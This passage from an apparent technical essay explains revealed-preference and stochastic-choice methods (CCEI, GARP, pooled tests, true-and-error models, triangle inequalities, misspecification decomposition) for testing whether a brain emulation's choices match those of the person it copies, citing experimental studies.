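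The researchers used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the usual standards, a value below 0.5 is poor and a value above 0.75 is good. For the CCEI, it was between 0.43 and 0.52 when people repeated the same format, and about 0.4 when the researchers compared different formats. It was 0.51 among 97 people who returned five months later. The Houtman–Maks index was little more reliable.

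The low reliability of the consistency scores seems to be due more to small differences between people than to erratic scores. Most participants were highly consistent, so even small fluctuations could change their ranking. A person's first score predicted their second only about half as well as the group's average did. Letting people revise some of their choices made neither the people more consistent nor the scores more reliable, so the fluctuations were probably not just mistakes that people would correct if they could.

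Because an emulation is compared with one person, how much the score varies when nothing has changed matters more than whether it can rank people. With at least 20 questions, Nitsch and colleagues found a typical variation within one person of 15% for the CCEI, which they considered relatively small. But 15% of a score of 0.9 is about 0.13, so a person who scores 0.95 before the scan and an emulation that scores 0.85 after it could easily be equally consistent. The variation for Houtman–Maks was 5%, so it may be the better index for this comparison.

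Practice also affects scores. In the larger study, the average CCEI was 0.037 higher the second time. An emulation that remembers the person's sessions could score higher for that reason alone, so the person should practice beforehand until their scores level off.

### New motives can pass the test

Suppose the person used to share generously, and the emulation keeps every token in every question. Its choices satisfy GARP perfectly, because a utility function that puts almost all its weight on the emulation's own money explains them. The same choices could come from a fault that always pushes the pointer to one end of the line. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the emulation has the person's motives or that it thought much about its choices.

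Choices about risk allow a stricter test. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, show that people with a CCEI near 1 can still choose dominated gambles. If the two goods in the example at the start of this section are payments from two equally likely accounts, then at the first prices (2, 4) costs 10 tokens, while (4, 2) offers the same payments with the same chances for 8. Someone who cares only about the money should not buy (2, 4), but a single purchase cannot violate GARP. Analysts can catch this mistake by adding the mirror image of each bundle to the test. This doesn't work for choices about giving, because it isn't irrational to treat oneself and a stranger differently.

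### Pooling the person's choices with the emulation's

The analyst can detect some changes of motive by pooling the two records and testing them as if one chooser had made all the choices. Suppose the person made the first purchase in the example and the emulation made the second. Each record is consistent alone, but the pooled record has a CCEI of 0.8. The person bought 4 units for the stranger when they cost twice as much as units for themselves, and the emulation bought only 2 when they cost half as much. No single increasing utility function fits both purchases. If neither was a mistake, the emulation has become less generous, whatever formula describes its preferences.

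Castillo and Freer, in *Revealed Differences* (2018), developed a test of this kind to compare people with one another. They call two people "revealed different" if the CCEI of their pooled choices is lower than the CCEI of either record alone by more than some tolerance ε:

min(CCEI of A, CCEI of B) − CCEI of the pool > ε

Comparing the pool with the less consistent record matters because both people may have been inconsistent to begin with. The tolerance is needed because adding choices can lower the CCEI but never raise it, so even two records from one unchanged person will usually score slightly lower when pooled.

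To set the tolerance, Castillo and Freer took the 50 choices that each Berkeley participant had made, repeatedly drew 25 of them, and compared the score on the 25 with the score on all 50. The median drop was 0.01, and in 95% of cases it was no more than 0.07. They then compared every pair of people in the Dutch sample:

| Tolerance | Share of Dutch pairs revealed different |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
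| 0.01 | 54% |
| 0.07 | 33% |

Even at the strictest tolerance, the test separated a third of the pairs without assuming any form of utility. The Houtman–Maks index failed here because its score can rise or fall as choices are added. It needed a tolerance of 0.7, at which it separated fewer than 1% of pairs. An index suitable for comparing two separate scores can therefore be unsuitable for testing pooled choices.

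The tolerance came from Berkeley and the pairs came from the less consistent Dutch sample, so 0.07 may have been too lenient or too strict for some of them. With an emulation the makers can avoid this problem, if they plan for it, by measuring the tolerance on the person. The person would answer a set of 25 budgets in two sessions before the scan, and the emulation would answer the same set in two sessions afterwards. The analyst then scores three kinds of pool, each with 50 choices:

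- both of the person's sessions
- both of the emulation's sessions
- one session from each

If the emulation has the person's preferences and is merely noisier, the mixed pool should usually score between the other two. If the mixed pool scores clearly below both, that suggests a changed preference. Repeating the calculation with random halves of each record would show how much the scores vary by chance. This design extends Castillo and Freer's method, and nobody has yet tested it on people whose preferences are known to have changed.

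The person's two sessions should be some time apart. According to *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models* (2022), pooling choices from different periods can make people look irrational when their preferences have only varied over time. If the person's generosity changes from week to week, two sessions on one afternoon will miss that, and the person's normal variation will then be mistaken for a difference between the person and the emulation.

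### Changes the pool misses and changes it invents

Many changes in preference leave the pool consistent. Suppose the person, who bought (2, 4) at the first prices, would have bought (2, 6) at the second. The emulation instead buys (3, 4) at the second prices, giving the stranger a third less. But (3, 4) would have cost 11 tokens at the first prices, more than the person had, so the person's purchase doesn't show a preference for (2, 4) over (3, 4), and there is no contradiction. With only these two budgets, the emulation's gift has to fall from 6 to 3⅓ before the pool violates GARP. Adding budgets whose lines cross at other points would let the test detect smaller changes.

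Two different choices from the same budget also don't contradict each other. If the person buys (2, 4) at the first prices and the emulation buys (8, 1), both spend 10 tokens, and GARP allows for indifference between the two bundles. The change is obvious from the two purchases, but the test can detect it only through purchases at other prices.

The size of a violation is also a poor guide to the size of the change. If the emulation buys (5, 0) at the second prices, the pooled CCEI is still 0.8, as it was for (4, 2). Cutting the emulation's budget by a fifth removes the contradiction in both cases, and the index records only the smallest cut that does so. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, makes a general version of this objection and proposes measuring how many pairs of bundles two choosers would rank in opposite orders. Since choices never reveal a complete ranking, the method gives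 a lower and an upper limit for that number. If the limits are far apart, the makers would at least learn that their questions were not good enough.

Noise can cause the opposite error. Sharing equally was the most common strategy among Nitsch and colleagues' participants. Suppose the person and the emulation both aim for an equal split, 3⅓ units each, but both miss slightly. The person buys (3, 3.5) at the first prices and the emulation buys (3.5, 3) at the second. Each could have bought the other's bundle for 9.5 tokens, so the pooled choices violate GARP with a CCEI of 0.95, even though their preferences are identical. If both are equally likely to miss in either direction, this happens a quarter of the time. A violation alone is therefore no evidence of changed motives, and the noisier the person was before the scan, the larger the drop in CCEI must be to count as such evidence.

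### Tests for a change in taste

Economists have faced a similar problem with markets, where people may buy less of something because its price rose or because they no longer want it. Chalfant and Alston examined the common claim that health worries had turned consumers away from red meat. They warned that fitted demand equations may be wrong, creating a serious risk of finding changes in taste that never happened, so they applied revealed preference tests to American and Australian data instead. If the purchases from before and after the supposed change satisfy GARP together, stable tastes could have produced them all.

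In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) calculated the smallest change in tastes that would make a series of purchases consistent, and used it to estimate how much of the change in tobacco consumption came from prices and how much from tastes. Applied to an emulation, their method would give a minimum size for the change in motives. The true change could be larger, for the same reason that a test on pooled choices can miss a change altogether.

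*A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis* (2025) comes closer to a conventional statistical test. It repeatedly samples choices from many people and sorts the people into groups whose choices satisfy GARP together. It then estimates the probability that two people share a utility function from how often they fall in the same group. The makers could include the person and the emulation in the sample, but they would also need budget choices from many other people.

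For most emulations, a pooled test will be less sensitive than a well-chosen fitted model, and is best used to check one. If the fitted w has fallen and the mixed pool is also much less consistent than the person's own sessions, the change in w is unlikely to come from the utility formula. If w has fallen but the mixed pool is as consistent as the person's own sessions, one stable utility function could explain both records almost equally well. Either the budgets were too weak to expose the change, which the random choosers would help to show, or the analyst fitted the wrong formula.

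## Repeating choices to tell error from shifting preference

A person's choices can be inconsistent for several reasons, and counting the inconsistencies doesn't show which one applies. Suppose someone choosing where to donate picks charity A over B, B over C, and C over A. They may rank the charities A, B, C and have pressed the wrong button on the last question. They may have preferred A at the start but come to like it less than C by the end. Or their preferences may be stable but circular, perhaps because they compare each pair on a different feature. In an emulation, a wrong button press would suggest noisy processing, and a change of mind would suggest an unsettled motive. Stable circular preferences would mean that no utility function could describe what the emulation wants.

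The number of contradictions is a poor guide even to how far a chooser is from a consistent ranking, because one reversed preference can create one contradiction or many. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine options numbered 0 to 101 and a chooser who always prefers the larger number, with one exception. If the exception is that 0 beats 2, the preferences contain one cycle: 2 beats 1, 1 beats 0, and 0 beats 2. If the exception is that 0 beats 101, they contain 100 such cycles, because every number from 1 to 100 forms one with 0 and 101.

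### Asking twice in one sitting

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error model assumes that a person's real preferences stay fixed within a block (one pass through the questions) but may change between blocks. So if the same question appears twice in a block and gets two different answers, one of them must be an error.

Let p be the probability that the person really prefers to give in a particular block, and let e be the error rate, which must be below one half. Errors are independent of each other. For an offer that appears twice in the block:

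P(give both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(keep both times) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

A person gives twice either by preferring to give and making no errors, or by preferring to keep and making two. The last formula, for how often the two answers differ, doesn't contain p, so the analyst can find the error rate without knowing what the person wants. If the answers differ 18% of the time, the error rate e is 0.1. The other two formulas then give p.

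The table covers one offer that appears twice on Monday and twice on Friday, with e = 0.1. It shows the probability of some possible records if the person preferred to give on both days, and if their preference had switched to keeping by Friday.

| Monday | Friday | Still prefers giving | Now prefers keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| give, give | give, give | 0.656 | 0.008 |
| give, give | keep, keep | 0.008 | 0.656 |
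| give, keep | keep, give | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The last two records each contain two decisions to give and two to keep, so they are equally inconsistent by a simple count. But the first of the two is 81 times more likely if the preference changed than if it stayed the same, while the second is equally likely either way and is evidence only of error.

Four answers to one offer can't determine the error rate, so the analyst needs many offers. Say the person answers 50 offers in this way. Within blocks, there are 100 pairs of answers, of which 18 disagree. Between blocks, the first answer on Monday differs from the first answer on Friday for 17 of the 50 offers, or 34%. If R is the rate of disagreement within blocks, D is the rate between blocks, and q is the share of preferences that changed, then

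D = R + q(1 − 2R)

Here q = (0.34 − 0.18)/0.64 = 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.1. Error alone would have produced 18% disagreement between the days, and changes in a quarter of the preferences account for the rest.

The same arithmetic could compare a person with an emulation, though nobody has used it that way. If the person's error rate is 0.1 and the emulation's is 0.2, their answers will disagree 26% of the time even if their preferences are identical. Disagreement of 38% would mean that a quarter of the preferences differ. That difference should be judged against how much the person's own preferences change, and in this example a quarter of them changed between Monday and Friday. Measuring this baseline requires repeating choices both within each session and between sessions.

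### People who really prefer the worse gamble

*Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) applied the model to dominated gambles. In one question, the better gamble was an urn with 90 tickets worth $96, five worth $14 and five worth $12. The worse one had 85 tickets worth $96, five worth $90 and ten worth $12. The better urn offers at least as high a chance of winning any given sum or more, and for some sums a higher one, but the $90 tickets make the worse urn look attractive. Each block contained two questions of this kind.

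To show why the raw rate of bad choices can mislead, they describe two invented people who each complete 20 blocks:

| | Better gamble twice | One of each | Worse gamble twice | Worse gamble overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 9 blocks | 9 blocks | 2 blocks | 33% |
| Joe | 12 blocks | 4 blocks | 4 blocks | 30% |

Jane often contradicts herself within a block, so her error rate is high, at 0.34. Errors at that rate would lead her to pick the worse gamble both times in about 2.3 of the 20 blocks, and she did so in 2. Her record is consistent with always preferring the better gamble. Joe's error rate is only 0.11, so errors would lead him to pick the worse gamble both times in only about 0.25 blocks, but he did so in 4. He seems to have preferred the worse gamble in about 24% of the blocks, although he chose it slightly less often than Jane did.

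The real participants were 102 psychology students, who each attended two 90-minute sessions a week apart. The median student chose the worse gamble 69% of the time. After correcting for error, Birnbaum and Bahra estimated that 86 of the 102 really preferred it in at least some blocks, and that 39 of those 86 preferred it in every block. The median error rate was 0.17.

Most of these choices were therefore not slips. Dominated options measure the tremble rate only when the person can easily see which option is worse, as when giving money away would help nobody. When a dominated option is hard to recognize, an emulation that chooses it may be copying the person faithfully.

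The study also found signs that preferences changed between blocks. When a person's true preference varies this way, two bad choices should occur together in a block more often than expected from their separate frequencies. Among students whose estimated preferences varied, 34 showed this pattern and 12 showed the opposite. Those who completed at least ten blocks also chose the worse gamble somewhat less often over time, on average 69% of the time in the first two blocks and 60% in the ninth and tenth.

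The model makes two testable predictions. Its error rate is below one half, so the two answers in a block should disagree less than half the time. The two orders of disagreement should also be equally common. The model fitted seven students poorly. One of them chose the worse gamble 20 times in 21 blocks on one question but only three times on the other, so the two questions may not have been equivalent for everybody. Birnbaum and Bahra also concede that preferences themselves may change from one trial to the next. The model would then count any change within a block as error and overestimate the error rate.

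### Rankings that change from one choice to the next

Regenwetter and colleagues allow preferences to change at any time. They illustrate this with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her rankings on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over many meetings, she picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Her majority choices make her preferences appear circular, although her ranking on any given day is not.

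In their mixture model, for each choice the person draws a complete ranking from some distribution and follows it without error. The probability of choosing X over Y is the total probability of the rankings that put X above Y.

This limits the choice shares. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A", so the three choice probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Because the person must pick one option from each pair, the probability of choosing C over A is one minus that of choosing A over C, and the limit can also be written as

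P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is a triangle inequality. The adviser's three shares add up to exactly 2, so she satisfies it. Another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time. Those shares add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce them, even though this adviser's majority choices form a consistent ranking (A, then B, then C). With up to five options, choices fit the mixture model if and only if they satisfy every triangle inequality.

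The next table applies the limit to five choosers. The last column gives the chance that two answers to the same question within a block disagree, assuming the adviser's ranking stays fixed throughout.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum (limit 2) | Disagreement within a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking ABC, errs 1/3 of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 44% |
| Ranking changes by day, never errs | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0% |
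| Stable circle, errs 1/3 of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 44% |
| Stable circle, errs 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 18% |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 50% |

The inequalities detect a circular preference only if the chooser's error rate is below a third. Choices that follow a fixed ranking with some errors also satisfy the inequalities, so a pass doesn't show whether inconsistency came from errors or from changes of preference. Repeating choices within a block helps distinguish the two. It also separates the adviser from the noisy circular chooser, whose overall choice shares are identical to hers.

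Regenwetter and colleagues tested 107 published or shared data sets of choices from groups of people. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four by a statistically significant margin, about as many as expected by chance. Much of the published evidence for circular preferences may therefore reflect variation in what people want.

Birnbaum and Bahra object that the statistical test treats repeated answers as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Students in their own experiment often repeated answers within a block more than they would if the answers were independent. When answers aren't independent, the inequalities still hold for the underlying probabilities, but the test's significance levels may be wrong.

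### Unstable choices after frontal brain damage

The distinction between variable and circular preferences has changed how researchers interpret damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, above the eyes. Brain imaging links activity in this region to how much people value what they are offered. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) found that people with damage there were more likely to violate GARP, the consistency condition for budget choices. They concluded that the region is critical for choosing the option with the highest value.

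But fluctuating values would also produce GARP violations, even if each choice followed the person's values at the time. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, proposed that the values of patients with this damage vary from trial to trial. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, then tested whether the patients' preferences were circular or merely variable.

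They recruited 13 people with ventromedial damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. The injuries came from strokes, bleeding or the removal of tumours, typically about ten years earlier. Everyone chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. In each category, five items made ten pairs, and each pair appeared 15 times over two sessions, usually about a week apart. The researchers kept repeats of a pair at least a few trials apart and swapped the items' sides, to make people less likely to repeat an answer from memory. They also showed every pair from a separate set of ten or eleven items once, so that they could count cycles as earlier studies had done.

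The patients with ventromedial damage had no significant violations of the triangle inequalities in 39 tests across all categories. In 34 of those tests, their choices satisfied every inequality outright. The healthy people had five significant violations in 60 tests, mostly with gambles.

The patients' choices were still less stable. On the pairs that appeared once, 9.9% of their choices were cyclical, compared with 5.7% for the healthy group. Yu and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which noise was 0.12 for the patients and 0.09 for the healthy group, and no other parameter differed significantly. The patients were also faster when they chose the item they usually ranked lower, taking 4.8 seconds on average against 6.4. Yu and colleagues concluded that the region makes preferences stable but that people can choose according to value without it.

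The evidence for greater variability is stronger than the evidence that the patients had no circular preferences. As the table of choosers shows, a coin-flipper would usually satisfy the inequalities, and so might somebody with a circular preference and many errors. It helps that some of the shares were far from one half. For example, one of the four patients with significantly more cycles than the healthy group chose their favourite gamble over their second favourite all 15 times. But 15 repeats per pair, fewer than the 20 researchers usually recommend, could be too few to detect a weak circular preference.

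Whether a difference is labelled "noise" also depends on which parameter of the diffusion model the analyst fixes. Yu and colleagues fixed the boundary separation because the model fitted best that way. If they had fixed the noise instead, the same difference would have appeared as lower boundary separation and lower drift in the patients, each by about 25%, and the patients would have seemed less cautious and less sensitive to the options.

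The patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes also made cyclical choices significantly more often than the healthy group, 9.1% of the time, although earlier studies had found this increase only after ventromedial damage. Yu and colleagues suggest that the gambles may be responsible, since other frontal areas are involved in decisions about risk and the earlier studies had not included gambles. These patients' fitted noise was 0.07, no higher than the healthy group's. A makers' report would therefore have put the two groups of patients together if it used only cycles, but separated them if it used only fitted noise.

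These results are also fragile, since they come from only 13 patients. The difference in noise between the patients and the healthy group was barely significant (p = 0.047), as was the difference in cycles (p = 0.05, in a one-tailed test for an increase). The review *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023) describes the inconsistency after such damage as small and not always present. Greater variability also doesn't rule out a change in what people want. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage alters how specific attributes are weighed* (Vaidya, Sefranek and Fellows, 2017) reports that damage to this region also changes how much weight people give to particular features of an option. If an emulation had a fault in the same region, its preferences and its noise might both have changed.

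### When people want to be inconsistent

Some people prefer to mix their answers, so a changed answer may be neither an error nor a changed preference, though all these methods treat it as one or the other. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (working paper 2015, journal article 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students to choose between lotteries. In one question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens with a 75% chance and 77 otherwise, and the second paid 16 or 94 with equal chances. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

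When repeats of a question were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer at least once. In another part of the experiment, the same question came up three times in a row, and the students were told in advance that it would. Even then, 71% of them gave different answers. Forgetting could hardly explain this, and a change of taste within a few seconds seems unlikely. Almost all the switching was on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

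Agranov and Ortoleva paid the students for only one randomly selected choice from these two parts, so the students had no financial reason to spread their answers. Yet 29% paid a token at least once to have the computer flip a coin for them. In a later questionnaire, most of those who had varied their answers said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. People may invent reasons afterwards, but the paid coin flips are harder to explain that way.

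People also want to mix in choices like the giving example. In a follow-up about dividing money between participants, 42% varied their answers over three consecutive repeats. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes another experiment in which people could keep €7.50, take €5 and give €5 to somebody else, or let a coin decide. About a third chose the coin, compared with 6% when both options paid only themselves.

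Deliberate mixing doesn't fully explain inconsistency. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that preferences also vary and that people make mistakes. Their original result depends on the assumption that tastes don't change between consecutive repeats, and their data can't exclude a fresh change of taste at every question. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) repeated the finding and reported that neither task difficulty nor mental load could account for it. Mixing was more common when prominent features of the lotteries favored different choices.

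The true-and-error model can fail when people mix their choices on purpose. If somebody wants to give half the time and decides afresh at each question, their two answers in a block will disagree half the time. The estimated error rate is then 0.5, and p drops out of the equations. If they instead give exactly once in every block, their answers will always disagree, which is more often than the model allows, so the analyst can at least see that something is wrong.

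Deliberate mixing also makes an emulation harder to judge. An emulation that stopped mixing would have a higher fitted θ and look more precise than the person, even though it had lost a preference for hedging or for sharing by turns. If the emulation kept that preference, taking the majority of its answers would override it. The makers could check for mixing by offering both the person and the emulation a coin flip at a small cost, and by asking a few questions several times in a row after warning them about the repetition.

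### Restarting from a saved state

Judging from how computer simulations work, the makers of an emulation could save its complete state, ask a question, record the answer, then restore the saved state and ask again, which is impossible with people. The emulation would not remember its earlier answer and would be no more tired or practised than before. Researchers who test people can only reduce the effects of memory, fatigue and practice, as Yu and colleagues did by spacing out their repeats.

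Restarting could also create a false impression of perfect consistency. Computers usually produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the makers restore the same state with the same seed and input, and the program runs identically each time, the emulation will always give the same answer, so a thousand repeats contain no more information than one. The disagreement rate would be zero, and a softmax fit would push θ towards infinity, even if the emulation had nearly chosen the other option.

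To measure the noise, the makers need to change the seed at each restart. The variation then comes from the randomness they built into the simulated cells, so it will resemble the person's only if they modeled that randomness accurately. If they built in none, changing the seed would have no effect.

Restarts from one state also leave out most of the reasons a person's preferences vary, such as mood, hunger or something they have just heard. The makers can include these by saving the emulation at several times and treating each saved state as a block. For example, it might give 90% of the time when restarted from Monday's state and 20% of the time when restarted from Tuesday's. Overall, it gives 55% of the time, so a softmax fit to the pooled answers would make it look nearly indifferent, even though it leans strongly towards giving on Monday and against it on Tuesday. About half the variance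 in its answers comes from the difference between the days and half from randomness within each day.

These restarts should not replace the ordinary test. The person gave the baseline answers while remembering earlier ones, getting tired and gaining practice. Someone who hedges by giving on one question and keeping on the next has to remember the first answer, which an emulation restored after every question can't do. The emulation could look more consistent than the person simply because the test prevented it from hedging this way. For a comparison with the baseline, it should answer the whole sequence without restarts, in sessions spaced like the person's. The makers can then restart it from saved states to find out where its inconsistency comes from.

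## When the noise term hides a different rule of choice

An emulation can answer every repeated question the same way and still have a low fitted θ. This happens when it follows a rule that the utility formula cannot express, because the fit treats every departure from the formula as noise.

Suppose the emulation gives up 4 units if the stranger would gain more than 8, as someone with w = 0.5 and no noise would. But it has acquired a new rule and now refuses if the stranger would gain more than 16, perhaps because such a large gift seems unfair. It never makes a mistake in following these rules. The makers ask about five offers equally often and fit the usual formula.

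| Stranger's gain b | What the emulation does | Fitted chance of giving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | always keeps | 0.21 |
| 8 | always keeps | 0.29 |
| 12 | always gives | 0.39 |
| 16 | always gives | 0.50 |
| 20 | always keeps | 0.61 |

The emulation is perfectly reliable, and its concern for the stranger has changed only for large gifts. But the best fit has w = 0.25 and θ = 0.44, which would make the emulation seem half as generous and less than half as reliable as a person who had w = 0.5 and θ = 1. The error comes from misspecification, a mismatch between the utility function the analyst fits and the rule the chooser follows.

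### Splitting the misfit into two parts

Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, developed a way to measure how much of a poor fit comes from misspecification. It applies to budget choices and has four steps:

1. Take one utility function from the family under test, with particular parameter values.
2. For each choice, find the cheapest bundle that this function ranks at least as high as the one the person bought. If it costs less than the person spent, then according to this function the person wasted the difference.
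3. Express each waste as a share of the budget, and combine the shares by taking the square root of their average square.
4. Try other parameter values and keep those that give the smallest total.

In the GARP example, the person makes two contradictory purchases, (2, 4) and then (4, 2) at reversed prices, each for 10 tokens. If the family is x^k · y^(1−k), its best member has k = ½ and ranks the two bundles equally. At the first prices, the person could have bought (4, 2) for 8 tokens, so the waste is 20%. The waste is also 20% at the second prices, and the total misfit is 0.20.

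Halevy and colleagues prove that if the search covers essentially every continuous utility function, the smallest possible total equals Varian's index, the smallest set of budget cuts that removes all contradictions. The misfit of any narrower family therefore has two parts:

total misfit = Varian's index + extra loss from using only that family

In the example, cutting one of the two budgets by a fifth is enough to make the choices consistent, so Varian's index is √(0.2²/2) = 0.14. The other 0.06 comes from the choice of family. A wider family can reduce the 0.06 but not the 0.14, which depends only on the person's choices.

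In the Berkeley experiment, the fitted family described one participant who chose inconsistently better than another who chose consistently. The consistent participant had no GARP violations, but the fitted family implied a waste of 13.2%. The inconsistent participant had 114 violations and a total waste of only 5.6%, of which inconsistency accounted for 2.9 points.

Halevy and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 203 students in Vancouver. Misspecification made up more than 90% of the total misfit for about three quarters of the students, and at least half for all of them. The misfit was usually modest, since misspecification was at most 5% for about two thirds of the students.

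The second part can still contain mistakes, because a person can choose a dominated gamble without violating GARP, and the decomposition then counts that choice as misspecification. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested the axioms of expected utility separately. For most people, violations of independence, the axiom that rival theories usually relax, were small relative to violations of consistent ranking or failures to avoid dominated gambles. Replacing expected utility with a more elaborate theory may therefore leave much of the misfit.

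### What fitted dispersion measured in four studies

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, tested whether both kinds of misfit end up in the noise parameter. They combined four studies in which people divided a budget between two equally likely accounts:

| Participants | Number | Choices each |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley students and staff | 47 | 50 |
| Dutch adults | 1,182 | 25 |
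| Vancouver students | 203 | 22 |
| Kidney donors in Iran's paid market | 218 | 25 |

For each person they fitted a disappointment-aversion model, in which a pair of payoffs has utility

u(larger payoff) + a · u(smaller payoff)

The parameter a is at least 1. When a = 1, the model reduces to expected utility, and higher values give extra weight to the worse outcome. A second parameter, ρ, sets the curvature of u. Choices follow a softmax rule with dispersion σ = 1/θ, so a higher σ means noisier choices. The utilities in each question were divided by their spread to limit the effect of curvature on σ.

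As expected, less consistent people had a higher σ. A CCEI 0.10 lower was associated with a σ about 0.10 higher (the median σ in the Dutch sample was 0.165). But misspecification also predicted σ. Among 770 people with reliable measures of both misspecification and inconsistency, σ was 0.023 higher for each extra 0.01 of misspecification and 0.019 higher for each extra 0.01 of inconsistency.

The link with misspecification persisted among 208 people with no detected inconsistency. Some of them may still have bought dominated gambles, but the link also held, though more weakly, among 47 people whose choices came very close to satisfying a stricter test that detects such purchases. Buying dominated gambles is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

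Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi then estimated the relationship on 235 people from the other three studies and used it to predict σ for 535 people in the Dutch sample. The prediction explained 82% of the variation in σ (R² = 0.816) when it used both parts of the misfit, and 33% when it used inconsistency alone.

The first figure is less surprising than it looks, because the two measures of misfit came from the same Dutch choices as σ, even though the equation came from other people. The result shows that σ depends heavily on how well the formula suits the person, and that this dependence is similar in quite different populations. It doesn't show that anyone could predict a person's σ from a separate set of choices.

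They also compared the estimates with cognitive ability, using a short reasoning test in the Dutch sample and an IQ test in the Iranian one. Across 777 people, σ was 0.031 lower for each standard deviation increase in test score, but neither preference parameter was significantly related to ability. Among people with equal CCEIs, the difference in σ shrank to 0.007. Ability therefore seems to be related mainly to how consistent people's choices are. For an emulation, this suggests that a fall in the CCEI would be better evidence of poorer thinking than a rise in σ, although neither would be conclusive.

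### A simple rule that looks like heavy noise

People's true rules are unknown, so Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi also simulated choosers. Some followed the disappointment-aversion model. Others followed a guarantee rule. They first secured 10 tokens in each account, or as much as they could afford, and then spent the rest on the cheaper account. Halevy and colleagues had described this rule after seeing a similar pattern in one of their students, and had shown that some utility functions would produce exactly these choices.

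The next table shows why the model can't reproduce it. The chooser has 100 points to spend, and a token in account A costs 2 points. The last column uses the model without noise, with the simulation's values of a = 1.47 and ρ = 0.21.

| Price of a token in B | Guarantee rule (A, B) | Disappointment-aversion model (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| just over 2 | 40, 10 | 25, 25 |
| 4 | 30, 10 | 34, 8 |
| 6 | 20, 10 | 45, 2 |

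As B becomes more expensive, the model predicts a riskier split, but the guarantee rule produces a safer one because securing the 10 tokens in B leaves less to spend on A. No values of a and ρ reproduce this shift toward safer splits, so it appears as noise in the fit.

The researchers added random errors to every simulated choice and adjusted them until each type of chooser had a CCEI of 0.97 or 0.88. They included expected-utility choosers as a control because the fitted model can express that rule exactly.

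| Rule followed | CCEI | Average fitted σ | Average fitted ρ | Average fitted a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment aversion | 0.97 | 0.034 | 0.288 | 1.227 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.88 | 0.121 | 0.277 | 1.076 |
| Expected utility | 0.97 | 0.042 | 0.199 | 1.020 |
| Expected utility | 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.173 | 1.057 |
| Guarantee rule | 0.97 | 0.217 | 0.545 | 1.000 |
| Guarantee rule | 0.88 | 0.279 | 0.419 | 1.010 |

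At a CCEI of 0.97, σ was more than six times as high under the guarantee rule as under disappointment aversion. The consistent rule-followers also had a higher σ than the choosers who followed the model but made much larger errors. An analyst who used σ to rank decision quality would wrongly put the rule-followers last.

The noise term absorbed only some of the mismatch between the fitted model and the guarantee choosers' rule, and the rest distorted the preference estimates. With a = 1, these choosers appeared to give the worse outcome no extra weight, although their rule puts a safe minimum first. Their fitted curvature was nearly twice that of the disappointment-averse choosers.

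Errors also affected the preference estimates when the model was right. The true a was 1.47 for the disappointment-averse choosers, but the average estimate was 1.23 with small errors and 1.08 with larger ones. Even these choosers did not fully match the fitted model, because the simulated errors disturbed the ratio of the two amounts, whereas softmax assumes that errors depend on utility. Each average comes from only 26 to 39 simulated choosers, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

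### How far the result extends

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi limit their conclusion to one kind of task and one family of models. The same decomposition might give different results for yes-or-no offers or for choices about giving. They also don't estimate how much of people's σ comes from each source, since the simulation only illustrates the mechanism.

Another limit is that the search for the best parameters did not converge for 734 of the 1,650 people. Less consistent people were slightly more likely to be among them. When the researchers included the unconverged estimates, both parts of the misfit still predicted σ about as strongly. But a team making an emulation would have only one person to fit, and might end up with no usable estimate.

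The fitted σ also depended on how the researchers divided each continuous budget line into the finite set of options they needed to apply softmax. When they used 100 evenly spaced points instead of their usual method, the new estimates of σ correlated at only 0.56 with the originals, compared with 0.74 for ρ. The makers should use the same set of options for the person and the emulation.

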